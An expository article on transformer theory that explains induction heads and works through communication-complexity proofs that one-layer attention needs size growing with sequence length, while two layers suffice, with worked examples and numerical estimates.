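# Why induction needs two attention layers: lower bounds, constructions and the memory view of weights

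## The induction task and how attention reads a sequence

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and predicts the next token at every position. Induction is one of the simplest ways a transformer can use its input. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the sequence and A appears again, the network predicts B. The pair need not make sense in any language or occur in the training data, because the network gets the association from the sequence itself. This ability to use new associations without changing the weights is called in-context learning.

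*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic study, described the mechanism in small transformers and named its main component the "induction head". The study found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which move information from one position to another. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), a 2022 follow-up attributed most in-context learning in transformers to induction heads. Theorists have since asked how large a one-layer transformer must be to do induction, and how small a two-layer one can be.

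### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. These vectors have $m$ coordinates, where $m$ is called the embedding dimension. Before the first attention layer, the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ therefore depends only on $i$ and the token at that position.

An attention head brings in information from other positions. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of transformers built by hand, define it through three vectors at each position, which the head computes with three matrices of learned weights:

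$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what position $i$ looks for, the key $k_i$ what it offers for matching, and the value $v_i$ what it passes on. To compute its output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every position up to and including $i$. These scores go through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

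$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The version in the *Cookbook* also divides each score by the square root of the key's length, which only rescales it. The restriction to earlier positions keeps a language model from using the tokens it has to predict. Softmax strongly favors the largest score. With scores of 0, 4, 0 and 0 over four positions, the second position gets about 95% of the weight, and raising the 4 to 10 gives it more than 99.9%. Such a head "attends to" the second position.

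The score for a pair of positions depends only on the vectors at those two positions. Other positions affect the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ only through the sum in the denominator.

The head multiplies $c_i$ by another matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to $x_i$, the vector at its position. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128, so different heads can put their results in different subspaces without interfering with one another.

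A layer is a set of heads that work in parallel on the same stream. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's outputs, but heads in the next layer can use all of them. Standard transformers put a feed-forward layer (MLP) after each attention layer. The MLP is a small nonlinear network that acts on each position separately. Because it moves no information between positions, "layers" here always means attention layers. Much of the theory is about attention-only transformers, which omit the MLPs and a rescaling step called layer normalization. A final matrix converts the stream at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

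### Induction on a short sequence

Yang and colleagues illustrate induction on the sequence ACABDACDCA, which ends in A.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Token before it | – | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |

A appears earlier at positions 1, 3 and 6, followed by C, B and C respectively. The most recent A was followed by C, so the prediction is C.

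A single head at position 10 can easily find the earlier As, since its query contains A and so do the keys at positions 1, 3 and 6. But the value at position 6 depends only on the token A and the number 6, so the network cannot recover the C at position 7 from it. The head would have to attend to position 7, but the key there depends only on the token C and the number 7, neither of which shows that an A came just before. Changing the A at position 6 to a D changes the correct prediction from C to B, because the most recent A is then the one at position 3. However, the key at position 7 and its score against the query at position 10 stay the same. Muşat and colleagues note that B and the second A initially have no information in common.

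Two layers get around this by having a first-layer head copy each token to the next position. Position 7 then holds the third row of the table as well as the second, and a second-layer head can match its query for A against the copied A and return the C. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a small two-layer attention-only model. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer induction heads computed their keys from what that head had written. The researchers also tested the model on a random string of tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, although statistics about which words tend to follow which could not have helped.

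### What a one-layer model stores

Elhage and colleagues analyzed models with fewer layers by multiplying out the weights. With no attention layers, the network can predict the next token only from the present one, so the best it can do is store a table of bigrams, or pairs of neighboring tokens, in which "Obama" is likely after "Barack". A single attention layer adds a contribution from each head, and each contribution comes from two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives the score with which a present token attends to an earlier one. The other gives the effect of the attended token on the probability of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call the combined pattern a skip-trigram, which consists of an earlier token, a gap, the present token and the next one. In "keep … in mind", an earlier "keep" raises the probability of "mind"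 after "in".

They also found a characteristic error. A head splits the three-way pattern into two tables of pairs, so if it raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Most heads in one-layer models do a crude form of copying. By one summary statistic, which its inventors regard as imperfect, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Such a head makes an earlier token more likely to appear again where it would be plausible anyway. This falls well short of induction, because the tables record which tokens go together in general and cannot record which token followed which in the current sequence. For example, the sequences ACBDA and BCADA both contain A, B, C and D once each before the final A. If the model has no information about position, its head at the final A forms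 the same weighted average in both cases, so the model makes the same prediction, whereas induction requires C for the first sequence and D for the second.

Reading one-layer models as tables leaves out an effect that Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote. Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so a token that attracts a lot of attention leaves less for the others. Suppose the next token should be X after the earlier pairs AC and BD, and Y after AD and BC. Adding up separate contributions from single earlier tokens cannot produce this pattern, since each of A, B, C and D goes with X half the time and with Y the other half. Two attention heads in one layer can produce it. One head gives B a very high score and a value of zero, so it contributes nothing when B is present. When A is present instead, the head attends to C or D and writes X for C or Y for D. The other head ignores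 sequences with A in the same way, and when B is present it writes Y for C or X for D. With position vectors, a one-layer model can also tell ACBDA from BCADA. The tables are therefore good evidence of what small one-layer models tend to learn, but they don't prove what one layer cannot do.

### Three versions of the task

Theorems and experiments on induction do not all use the same version of the task, and a result about one version need not hold for another. The versions differ in what the model should predict when A has already appeared several times, and in whether induction is correct at every position.

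Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, ask for the token after the most recent match. Given tokens $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$, the output at position $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sigma_{j+1}, \quad \text{where } j \text{ is the largest index below } i \text{ with } \sigma_j = \sigma_i,$$

and a special "no match" symbol if there is no such $j$. The network has to produce the correct output at all $n$ positions. On ACABDACDCA the answer at the last position is C, and at position 9, whose token is C, it is D.

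Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, object that this formulation neglects all the matches but one, whereas an induction head picks up every earlier occurrence of the token. They define the target as an average over the whole sequence. With tokens written as vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$,

$$\mathrm{IH}_2 = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} \pi_s\, x_s, \qquad \pi_s = \frac{\exp(x_L^{\top} W^{\star} x_{s-1})}{\sum_{r=2}^{L-1} \exp(x_L^{\top} W^{\star} x_{r-1})} .$$

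Each token $x_s$ gets a weight according to how well the token before it, $x_{s-1}$, matches the last token, $x_L$. The matrix $W^{\star}$ defines what counts as similar, and its magnitude sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the best matches. If identical tokens score 4 and different ones score 0, the average on ACABDACDCA puts about 65% of the weight on C, 32% on B and a little over 1% each on A and D. As the score for a match grows, the weights approach two thirds for C and one third for B, the exact proportions among the tokens that came after an earlier A.

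Those limiting proportions have a name in the literature on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next token depends only on the last few. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, define the conditional $k$-gram as the distribution of the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens in the same sequence. For $k = 1$ this is

$$\hat{P}(x \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \frac{\text{number of positions } i \text{ with } x_{i-1} = x_n \text{ and } x_i = x}{\text{number of positions } i \text{ with } x_{i-1} = x_n}, \qquad 2 \le i \le n .$$

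The two definitions agree in the limit, except that Wang and colleagues leave the pair ending at the last position out of their sum. The average has a statistical advantage over the most recent match. If a Markov chain with unknown probabilities produced the sequence, then under a standard assumption about how those probabilities came about, these counts, with a small correction for pairs not yet seen, give the best possible estimate of the next token's distribution. Using only the most recent match discards most of that evidence.

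When A has appeared exactly once before, both versions of the task require the same token. Sanford and colleagues' one-layer proof relies on inputs of this kind, so its limit also applies to the averaging version. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), a paper on higher-order Markov chains, uses this argument to apply the limit to the conditional 1-gram.

Real text mixes induction with ordinary knowledge of the language, so *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) introduces a third version of the task, in which induction is right at some positions and wrong at others. Its synthetic sequences are 256 characters long, over a vocabulary of 65 characters. The generator draws most characters from fixed bigram statistics, using the frequency with which each character follows the current one in a small file of Shakespeare. A few characters are triggers. The generator draws an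 output character for every trigger, usually with equal probability for all 65, and puts that output after the trigger throughout the sequence. It draws the outputs again for each sequence. If the pairs for one sequence are (a, b) and (t, s), then every "a" in it is followed by "b" and every "t" by "s".

A network can thus learn the ordinary bigrams and store them in its weights, but it must read the trigger pairs from the sequence. Since a trigger's output never varies within a sequence, using the most recent match gives the same prediction as averaging over all matches. After any other token, the Shakespeare statistics predict the next token better, because the whole file gives a better estimate of what follows an "e" than a few earlier occurrences do.

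Triggers can be fixed or random. Fixed triggers are the same characters in every sequence, so the network can learn in advance where induction applies. Random triggers change with each sequence, so the network has to infer from context which repeated characters are triggers. In the trained two-layer models, the induction head responded only to the trigger characters when triggers were fixed, and to every repeated character when they were random. In the random case, the models often predicted the retrieved character when the ordinary statistics made it unlikely, which is sensible because an unlikely pair is a sign of a trigger.

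In a preliminary experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained transformers with one head per layer and an embedding dimension of 128. They scored only the characters after a trigger's second or later appearance, because the output after the first can't be predicted. The two-layer network got more than 99% of these right with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones, while the one-layer network got around 55%. Random guessing among the 65 characters would do far worse, so the one-layer network had learned something useful short of induction. The experiment tested only the weights that training found, so it leaves open whether other weights would have done better.

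### Measuring the size of a transformer

One layer can do induction if it is large enough. If each position stores its token in its own coordinate of the embedding and a head attends equally to all earlier positions, the output at the last position contains the entire sequence, and a sufficiently powerful final step can look up the answer. This construction needs an embedding dimension as large as the sequence length, so any claim that one layer is too weak must be stated in terms of the layer's size.

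Sanford and colleagues measure size by the product $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits of precision. Here $p$ is the number of bits to which the embeddings, queries, keys, values and head outputs can be rounded without changing any answer. Each head returns $m$ numbers of $p$ bits, so $h$ heads deliver about $hmp$ bits to a position, which is all a single layer can bring there from the rest of the sequence. One head with an embedding dimension of 128 and 32-bit numbers has a size of 4,096.

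This measure ignores several limits on real transformers. Sanford and colleagues allow the queries, keys and values to be any functions of a position and the vector at that position, whereas a real transformer computes them with matrices. They put no limit on the computation that turns the final vector into an answer. They also let every head return a vector of the full dimension $m$, although heads in practical models are usually much narrower than the residual stream. A lower bound proved under these looser assumptions also applies to ordinary transformers.

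They prove that one layer needs $hmp$ to grow at least in proportion to the sequence length $n$, while two layers can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and precision proportional to $\log n$. When $n$ is a million, $\log_2 n$ is about 20.

The product is the same whether a second head is added or the dimension of a single head is doubled. That works for an argument about how many bits get through, but the two changes can differ in other respects. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), which counts only heads, cites a result that two narrow heads can solve tasks that one head of any width cannot.

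## Proving that a small one-layer transformer cannot do induction

A failed training run shows only that training missed a solution. To rule out every setting of the weights at once, Sanford and colleagues argue by contradiction. If two people shared a small one-layer transformer that did induction, they could use it to pass information in fewer bits than the information takes up. They prove that if a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision solves the induction task on sequences of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

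$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

which means that $hmp$ is at least $cn$ for some constant $c > 0$ that does not depend on $n$. The proof comes from communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something when each of them holds only part of the input.

### The INDEX problem

In the INDEX problem, Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^{\star}$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob, who cannot reply, must then name the bit $f_{i^{\star}}$. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so the obvious solution is to send him all $k$.

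No message shorter than $k$ bits always works, by the pigeonhole principle. There are $2^k$ possible strings but only $2^k - 1$ such messages, counting the empty one, so at least two strings lead to the same message. Those two strings differ at some position. If Bob's number is that position, he has the same information in both cases, gives the same answer, and is wrong in one of them. For example, there are eight strings of three bits but only four messages of two bits. If Alice sends the same message for 101 as for 100, Bob cannot answer correctly for both when his number is 3.

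The ban on replies makes the problem hard. If Bob could speak first, he would send his number, which takes about $\log_2 k$ bits, and Alice would answer with one bit. For a string of a million bits, they would exchange 21 bits.

### Turning the problem into an induction task

Suppose now that Alice and Bob both have a copy of a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task over the symbols 0, 1 and ?. They can turn any INDEX problem into an input for it, a sequence of length $n = 2k + 1$:

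$$e_1,\ f_1,\ e_2,\ f_2,\ \dots,\ e_k,\ f_k,\ ?$$

Alice puts her bits in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions, writing ? just before the bit he needs and 0 before each of the other bits. The last symbol is always ?. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 3, the sequence is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 ?.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 | ? |
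| Who knows it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

The final ? has one earlier match, at position 5, and the token after that match is 1. So the correct output for the induction task at the last position is 1, which is Alice's third bit. If Bob's number were 2, Alice's tokens would be the same, but the sequence would be 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ? and the correct output would be 0.

The transformer's output at the last position is therefore always the bit Bob needs. He can't run the network because he doesn't know the tokens at the even positions. But if Alice can summarize their effect on the last position in a short message, Bob can finish the computation.

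### Splitting the attention average

Consider one head at the last position. Let $w_j$ be the exponential of the score between the last position and position $j$, and let $v_j$ be the value at position $j$. The query at the last position depends only on the token ? and the number $n$, which Alice and Bob both know. The key and the value at position $j$ depend only on $j$ and the token there. Alice can therefore compute $w_j$ and $v_j$ at every even position, and Bob can compute them at every odd one. The head's output is

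$$c_n = \frac{S_A + S_B}{Z_A + Z_B}, \qquad S_A = \sum_{j\ \text{even}} w_j v_j, \qquad Z_A = \sum_{j\ \text{even}} w_j,$$

where $S_B$ and $Z_B$ are the same sums over the odd positions. Bob lacks only $S_A$ and $Z_A$. For each head, Alice sends him

$$r = \frac{S_A}{Z_A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad s = \log Z_A .$$

The vector $r$ is the average of the values at Alice's positions and has $m$ coordinates, while $s$ is a single number. Bob recovers $Z_A = e^s$ and $S_A = r e^s$ and puts them into the formula.

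For example, suppose a head ignores position and has one-dimensional values. Let $w_j$ be 2 for the token 1, 1 for the token 0 and 4 for the token ?, with values 1, 0 and −1 respectively. Alice's bits 1, 0, 1 give $Z_A = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5$ and $S_A = 2 + 0 + 2 = 4$, so she sends $r = 0.8$ and $s = \log 5 \approx 1.61$. Bob's tokens 0, 0, ?, ? give $Z_B = 10$ and $S_B = -8$, so he computes $(4 - 8)/(5 + 10) \approx -0.27$, which is the head's output.

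Alice would have sent the same two numbers for the bits 1, 1, 0. The third bit of that string is different, so a network with only this head must give a wrong answer for one of the two strings. A head that uses positions can tell 101 from 110. But if Alice's numbers for all the heads together take fewer than $k$ bits, then by the pigeonhole principle some other pair of strings must share a message.

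Bob uses Alice's message to compute the output of every head, adds these outputs to the embedding of the final ?, and applies the network's final step to get the answer. This solves INDEX, so Alice's message must contain at least $k$ bits.

### Rounding the message

Alice has to round the real numbers she sends, because they could take infinitely many digits to write out. By the definition of $p$, an error of up to $2^{-p}$ in a head's output does not change the network's answers. Sanford and colleagues have Alice round $r$ and $s$ to within $2^{-3p}$.

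To see why this is accurate enough, write the head's output as a mixture of two averages:

$$c_n = \sigma\, r + (1 - \sigma)\, \frac{S_B}{Z_B}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{Z_A}{Z_A + Z_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s - \log Z_B)}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the share of the attention that goes to Alice's positions. It is an S-shaped function of $s$ with slope at most 1/4, so an error of $2^{-3p}$ in $s$ changes $\sigma$ by at most $2^{-3p}/4$. This is why Alice sends $\log Z_A$ instead of $Z_A$. The sum of exponentials $Z_A$ may be very large, but a small error in its logarithm has the same small effect on $\sigma$ whatever the size of $Z_A$.

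With $p$ bits, every coordinate of a value, and so of an average of values, is at most $2^p$ in absolute value. The two averages in the mixture therefore differ by at most $2 \cdot 2^p$ in any coordinate, and the error in the share changes the output by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2^{-2p}$. Rounding $r$ adds at most $2^{-3p}$, so the total error is below $2^{-p}$.

Each rounded number takes a number of bits proportional to $p$, and Alice sends $m + 1$ numbers for each of the $h$ heads. Her whole message thus has at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$, and since it needs at least $k$,

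$$C\,hmp \ge k = \frac{n - 1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C} .$$

Sanford and colleagues do not work out $C$, which matters when someone wants to apply the bound to a particular model.

### What the theorem allows

The INDEX argument counts the bits Alice sends and ignores how much computation she and Bob do. The proof therefore needs no limit on how the queries, keys and values depend on position and token, or on the final step, which Bob does alone. The bound covers any way of adding position vectors, any processing of single tokens before the attention layer, and a final feed-forward network of any size. It also holds however the network was trained.

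The inputs, by contrast, are simple. They use three symbols, the final token has exactly one earlier match, and only the output at the last position matters. A model with a larger vocabulary must also handle these sequences, so the bound applies to it too.

The argument depends on Alice being able to compute her sums without a message from Bob. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, study a task that shows how much this matters. The input is a list of $N$ tokens followed by a number, and the network must output the token at that position. One layer can do this with a width and precision proportional to $\log N$, even though the task looks like plain INDEX, with the list for Alice and the number for Bob.

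The construction gives every position a vector that is nearly orthogonal to all the others, which is possible in a number of dimensions proportional to $\log N$. The last token is a position number, and its query is the vector for that position. The query has a dot product of at least 3/4 with the right key and at most 1/4 with any other. Scaling up the scores then gives the right position at least three quarters of the attention.

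Alice can't summarize her tokens in this task, because the query depends on Bob's number, which she doesn't know. By contrast, the final ? in the induction sequence is the same whatever Bob's number is. His number affects the sequence only through the ? just before the answer, and in a one-layer network the key at the answer's position cannot depend on that ?.

A second attention layer removes this obstacle. Once a previous-token head in the first layer has copied each token one place forward, position 6 in the example holds both Bob's ? and Alice's 1. The second-layer key at that position then depends on Bob's number, so Alice can no longer compute her part of the sums.

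Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that, however the positions of an input of length $N$ are split between Alice and Bob, the two can compute a one-layer network's output by exchanging $3m(p + \log N)H$ bits, where $H$ is the number of heads. (Alice and Bob first exchange the largest score and subtract it from all the others, which keeps the exponentials within range.) The paper also shows that no protocol with a similar bound exists for two layers. If one did, a small two-layer network could not check whether the two halves of a string are equal, because two people who each hold one half must exchange a number of bits proportional to $N$ to find out. But a two-layer transformer with a width proportional to $\log N$ can do it. Its first layer copies each token of the first half to the matching position in the second half, a feed-forward network compares the pairs, and the second layer checks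 for any mismatch. The paper concludes that lower bounds for two layers will need other tools.

The method also applies to many other tasks for single layers. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) uses it for function composition, in which the network reads the tables of two functions $f$ and $g$, each with $n$ entries, and must output $g(f(x))$ for a given $x$. One layer cannot do this if $H(d+1)p < n \log n$, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. The factor $d+1$ is the same as for induction, with $d$ numbers for an average and one for the normalizing sum.

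### How close the bound is to the best possible

The one-layer network with a slot for every token has a width of about $n$, which is close to the bound. On the sequence 0 1 0 0 ? 1 ?, with 2 standing for ?, each position writes its token into its own coordinate of a seven-dimensional vector. A single head attends equally to all seven positions and returns $(0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 2)/7$. The final step multiplies by 7, finds the most recent 2 before the last position, which is in slot 5, and returns the 1 in slot 6.

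The head's output needs about $\log_2 n$ bits of precision to tell the multiples of $1/n$ apart, so this network's size is about $n \log_2 n$, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\log_2 n$. Packing several tokens into each coordinate removes that factor. For sequences of a million tokens drawn from three symbols, a 21-bit coordinate can hold 12 tokens as the digits of a base-3 number. The width then falls from a million to about 83,000, and $hmp$ is about 1.75 million. Therefore, no lower bound of this kind can grow faster than $n$.

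With more precision, each coordinate can hold still more tokens. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, points out that with unlimited precision a softmax layer can encode the entire input as a single number in one coordinate, from which a large enough output network can compute any function. This is why the bound has to include $p$.

A theorem that allows unlimited precision must restrict something else, such as the final step. Kozachinskiy proved the first lower bound of that type for one softmax layer, using VC dimension, a measure of how varied the functions in a family are. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* restricts the final step to a linear one and proves that $k$ heads cannot follow a chain of $k + 1$ lookups, however wide and precise they are. Ordinary induction is a chain of one lookup, so the result implies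 only that induction needs at least one head.

More heads can also substitute for more width. Suppose there is one head for each position $j$ before the last. In head $j$, position $j$ has a value of zero, and it gets a very high score if its token differs from the last token and a very low score if it matches. Position $j + 1$ gets a score halfway between the two and a value that encodes its token. All other positions get the very low score and a value of zero.

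If the token at $j$ does not match, nearly all the attention goes to position $j$ and the head returns almost nothing. If it does match, nearly all the attention goes to position $j + 1$, and the head returns the token there. The sum of the heads' outputs is the token after the match, or a count of the following tokens if there are several matches. With an alphabet of three symbols, each head needs only a few dimensions, and the gaps between the scores have to grow only like $\log n$ to keep the total leakage small. The final step no longer involves a search, but the layer needs $n - 1$ heads.

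### What "exponentially larger" means

Sanford and colleagues describe the size that one layer needs as "exponentially larger" than the size that is enough for two. The lower bound for one layer is linear in the sequence length $n$, while two layers need a size proportional only to $\log n$, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols. The gap is exponential because $n = 2^{\log_2 n}$. When the sequence length goes from a thousand to a million, the size that two layers need roughly doubles, while the lower bound for one layer becomes a thousand times larger.

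Some later papers leave out the comparison with two-layer transformers. Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, which proposes a modified attention rule, credits Sanford and colleagues with a proof that one layer needs a "width exponential in the sequence length". For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, that would be a width of around $2^{1000}$, but a width of 1,000 is enough for the network with one slot per token. In one place, Maitra also states the theorem for hard attention, which puts all the weight on a single position, although the proof is about ordinary softmax attention.

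*What One Cannot, Two Can* comes closer to the correct statement, claiming that a one-layer, single-head model needs a hidden dimension exponentially larger than the two-layer model's. But the two-layer model's dimension is constant, and the $\log n$ in its size comes from the precision, so the exponential gap is between the products $hmp$, not the dimensions. Yang and colleagues correctly state that a one-layer transformer cannot do induction if its size grows more slowly than the sequence length.

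### A bound with a sum in place of the product

The INDEX bound leaves room for a layer with a moderate number of heads and a moderate width, because the two multiply. With 1,000 heads and an embedding dimension of 1,000, the product $hm$ is already a million. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a bound in which the two add up. It concerns a one-layer transformer with $H$ heads, embedding dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision, which may include layer normalization and a feed-forward network. If the transformer computes what they call the conditional 3-gram on inputs of length $T$ over the symbols 0, 1 and 2, with an error of at most $1/(3T)$, then

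$$2pH + dp + 2 \ge \frac{T}{3} .$$

The proof uses a different communication problem, set disjointness. Alice and Bob each have a string of $L$ bits and want to know whether there is a position where both strings have a 1. A theorem of Yao from 1979 says that they must exchange at least $L$ bits, even if they can talk back and forth. They write their bits into a sequence made of blocks, each with a 2, one of Alice's bits and one of Bob's, and put a 2 and a 1 at the end:

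$$2,\ a_1,\ b_1,\ 2,\ a_2,\ b_2,\ \dots,\ 2,\ a_L,\ b_L,\ 2,\ 1 .$$

For Alice's bits 1, 0, 1 and Bob's bits 0, 1, 1, the sequence is 2 1 0 2 0 1 2 1 1 2 1. It ends in "2 1", which also appears in every block where Alice has a 1, followed by Bob's bit. Here those next tokens are 0 and 1, so the share of 1s is one half. In general, the share is the number of positions where both have a 1, divided by the number where Alice has one. It is zero exactly when the two strings have no 1 in common. (If Alice has no 1s, she already knows the answer.) A nonzero share is at least $1/T$, so an error of $1/(3T)$ is small enough for Bob to tell the two cases apart.

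This prediction depends on the last two tokens, so it is a conditional 2-gram by the definition Rajaraman and colleagues give earlier in the same paper. If each block and the ending started with two 2s instead of one, the prediction would be a conditional 3-gram and the constant in the bound would be somewhat smaller.

The protocol takes advantage of the fact that Bob can reply:

1. For each head, Alice sends the logarithm of her part of the normalizing sum. This costs $pH$ bits.
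2. Bob adds his own part and sends back the total for each head, for another $pH$ bits.
3. Alice now knows what to divide by. She computes her contribution to each head's output, adds up the contributions of all the heads just as the network does, and sends the result, a single vector of $d$ numbers. This costs $dp$ bits.
4. Bob adds his own contribution, runs the rest of the network and tells Alice the answer, which takes one bit.

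The total of $2pH + dp + 1$ bits must be at least $L = T/3 - 1$, and the theorem follows.

In the INDEX protocol, Alice never learns Bob's part of the normalizing sums. These sums differ from head to head, so she can't add up her contributions across heads and has to send a separate vector of $m$ numbers for each one, which gives the product $hm$. Letting Bob reply would not help, because INDEX with replies takes only about $\log_2 k$ bits and would give almost no lower bound. Set disjointness stays hard when both can send messages, so Rajaraman and colleagues can use the protocol with replies, which needs less communication, and get a stronger result.

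Their argument doesn't actually need a context of two tokens. Suppose Alice writes ? for each 1 in her string and 0 for each 0, Bob writes his bits unchanged, and the sequence ends in ?:

$$a'_1,\ b_1,\ a'_2,\ b_2,\ \dots,\ a'_L,\ b_L,\ ?$$

The symbol ? now appears exactly where Alice has a 1, and the next token is always Bob's bit. The fraction of 1s after earlier ?s is the same as before, so the protocol works unchanged. The blocks are shorter, and the bound becomes $2pH + dp + 2 \ge T/2$ for the conditional 1-gram, which is the averaging version of induction. This argument gives no bound for the version that uses only the most recent match, because Alice could tell Bob the position of her last 1.

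For the averaging version at this accuracy, a one-layer network needs many heads or a large embedding dimension. If $T$ is a million and $p$ is 20, $2H + d$ must be at least about 25,000. For a layer with 1,000 heads and an embedding dimension of 1,000, it is only 3,000.

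## Judging whether the proof explains the failure of a real one-layer model

The INDEX proof may explain the gap that Bietti and colleagues found on their trigger task, where one layer reached about 55% accuracy and two layers at least 95%. This depends on how large the single layer must be and how closely the trained network resembles the transformers in the proof.

### The bound in numbers

For the trained one-layer network, $h = 1$ and $m = 128$. Bietti and colleagues used PyTorch, which uses 32-bit numbers by default, so $p = 32$. The sequences were 256 characters long.

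With the rounding that Sanford and colleagues chose, each number in Alice's message costs about $4p$ bits: $3p$ after the binary point and up to $p$ before it. (The logarithm can cost a little more, but there is only one per head.) Her whole message has about

$$h(m+1) \cdot 4p = 129 \times 128 = 16{,}512 \ \text{bits}.$$

The proof rules out a correct network only if Alice holds more than about 16,500 bits. She holds about half the tokens, at one bit each, so the sequence must have more than about 33,000 tokens, roughly 130 times as many as in the experiment.

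A more careful count strengthens the bound. The proof still works with an error of $2^{-p-1}$ in the averages and $2^{-2p}$ in the logarithm, and this coarser rounding cuts the message to about 8,500 bits. Alice can also use the 64 characters other than ?, so each of her tokens carries six bits instead of one. Together, these changes lower the limit to about 2,800 tokens, still eleven times the length of the training sequences. For the bound to reach a length of 255, the network would have to give the same answers with its numbers rounded to two bits. The bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, which adds heads and dimension instead of multiplying them, allows lengths up to about 8,300 for the averaging version of the task.

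Larger models are even further from the limit. In *Phase Space Attention*, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) call the INDEX bound negligible for models with a billion parameters or more, but potentially consequential below 100 million, where a second layer takes up a larger share of the model. Saving a layer may well matter at that scale, but the bound doesn't make the second layer necessary there. For a layer with 12 heads that each return 64 numbers, as in a small language model, Alice's message would have about 100,000 bits at 32 bits per number, and the three-symbol proof would rule out induction only for sequences longer than 200,000 tokens.

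The theorem also concerns networks that never make a mistake, whereas 55% is an average over random sequences. Allowing a few errors lowers the bound only slightly. If Alice's bits are random, a Bob who is right 99% of the time still needs about 92% as many bits. It matters more that the training sequences are easier than the ones in the proof. An INDEX sequence contains the relevant pair once, among many similar pairs. The training sequences had three triggers each, and the fixed triggers were the three most common characters in the Shakespeare text, so the same pairs recurred often.

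A single layer can exploit this repetition. A head that attends equally to all earlier positions returns the frequency of each character, and a normally rare letter that has appeared 20 times is probably some trigger's output. The frequencies don't show which trigger, so a network that relied on them would be right often but far from always. This may account for much of the 55%, but the accuracy figure alone can't confirm it.

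### What the trained network could not compute

The one-layer construction with a slot for every token does induction because each position can write into its own coordinate. The trained network could not do this. It added a position vector to a token vector and multiplied the sum by a matrix, so a token contributed the same vector to the value wherever it stood. Position could still affect the attention weights. Suppose the weight halves with each step back from the last position, and each character has its own coordinate. Up to a constant factor, the head's output for a character is then a binary number whose digits mark the places where the character stands. For ACBDA, the four numbers are

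$$A = 1.0001, \qquad D = 0.1, \qquad B = 0.01, \qquad C = 0.001 .$$

The second 1 in A's number means that the earlier A is four steps back. The token after it is three steps back, and C is the character with a 1 in that place. These numbers contain the whole sequence, but a standard 32-bit number keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so a head of this kind would lose the order of tokens more than about 24 steps back. The final step, which in the trained network was a feed-forward layer with 512 hidden units and a linear map to the character scores, would also have to separate the digits. It's unclear whether a network of that size could do this, and even less clear how training would find a way to do it.

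Bietti and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because a single attention layer has difficulty modeling three-way interactions. In induction, these interactions are among the current token, its earlier match and the token after the match. Theorems identify the exact source of the difficulty for a layer with a linear readout, where each possible next token's score is a linear function of the head outputs.

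### One head with a linear readout

Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues (2026), in *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One*, study a task they call endpoint selection, which uses a directed graph (a set of points joined by arrows). The input consists of an arrow's start, its end, an indicator (1 or 2) and the symbol #. The network must output the start if the indicator is 1 and the end if it is 2. They prove that one head with a linear readout cannot do this for any graph in which the arrows form a cycle, even with unlimited width and precision.

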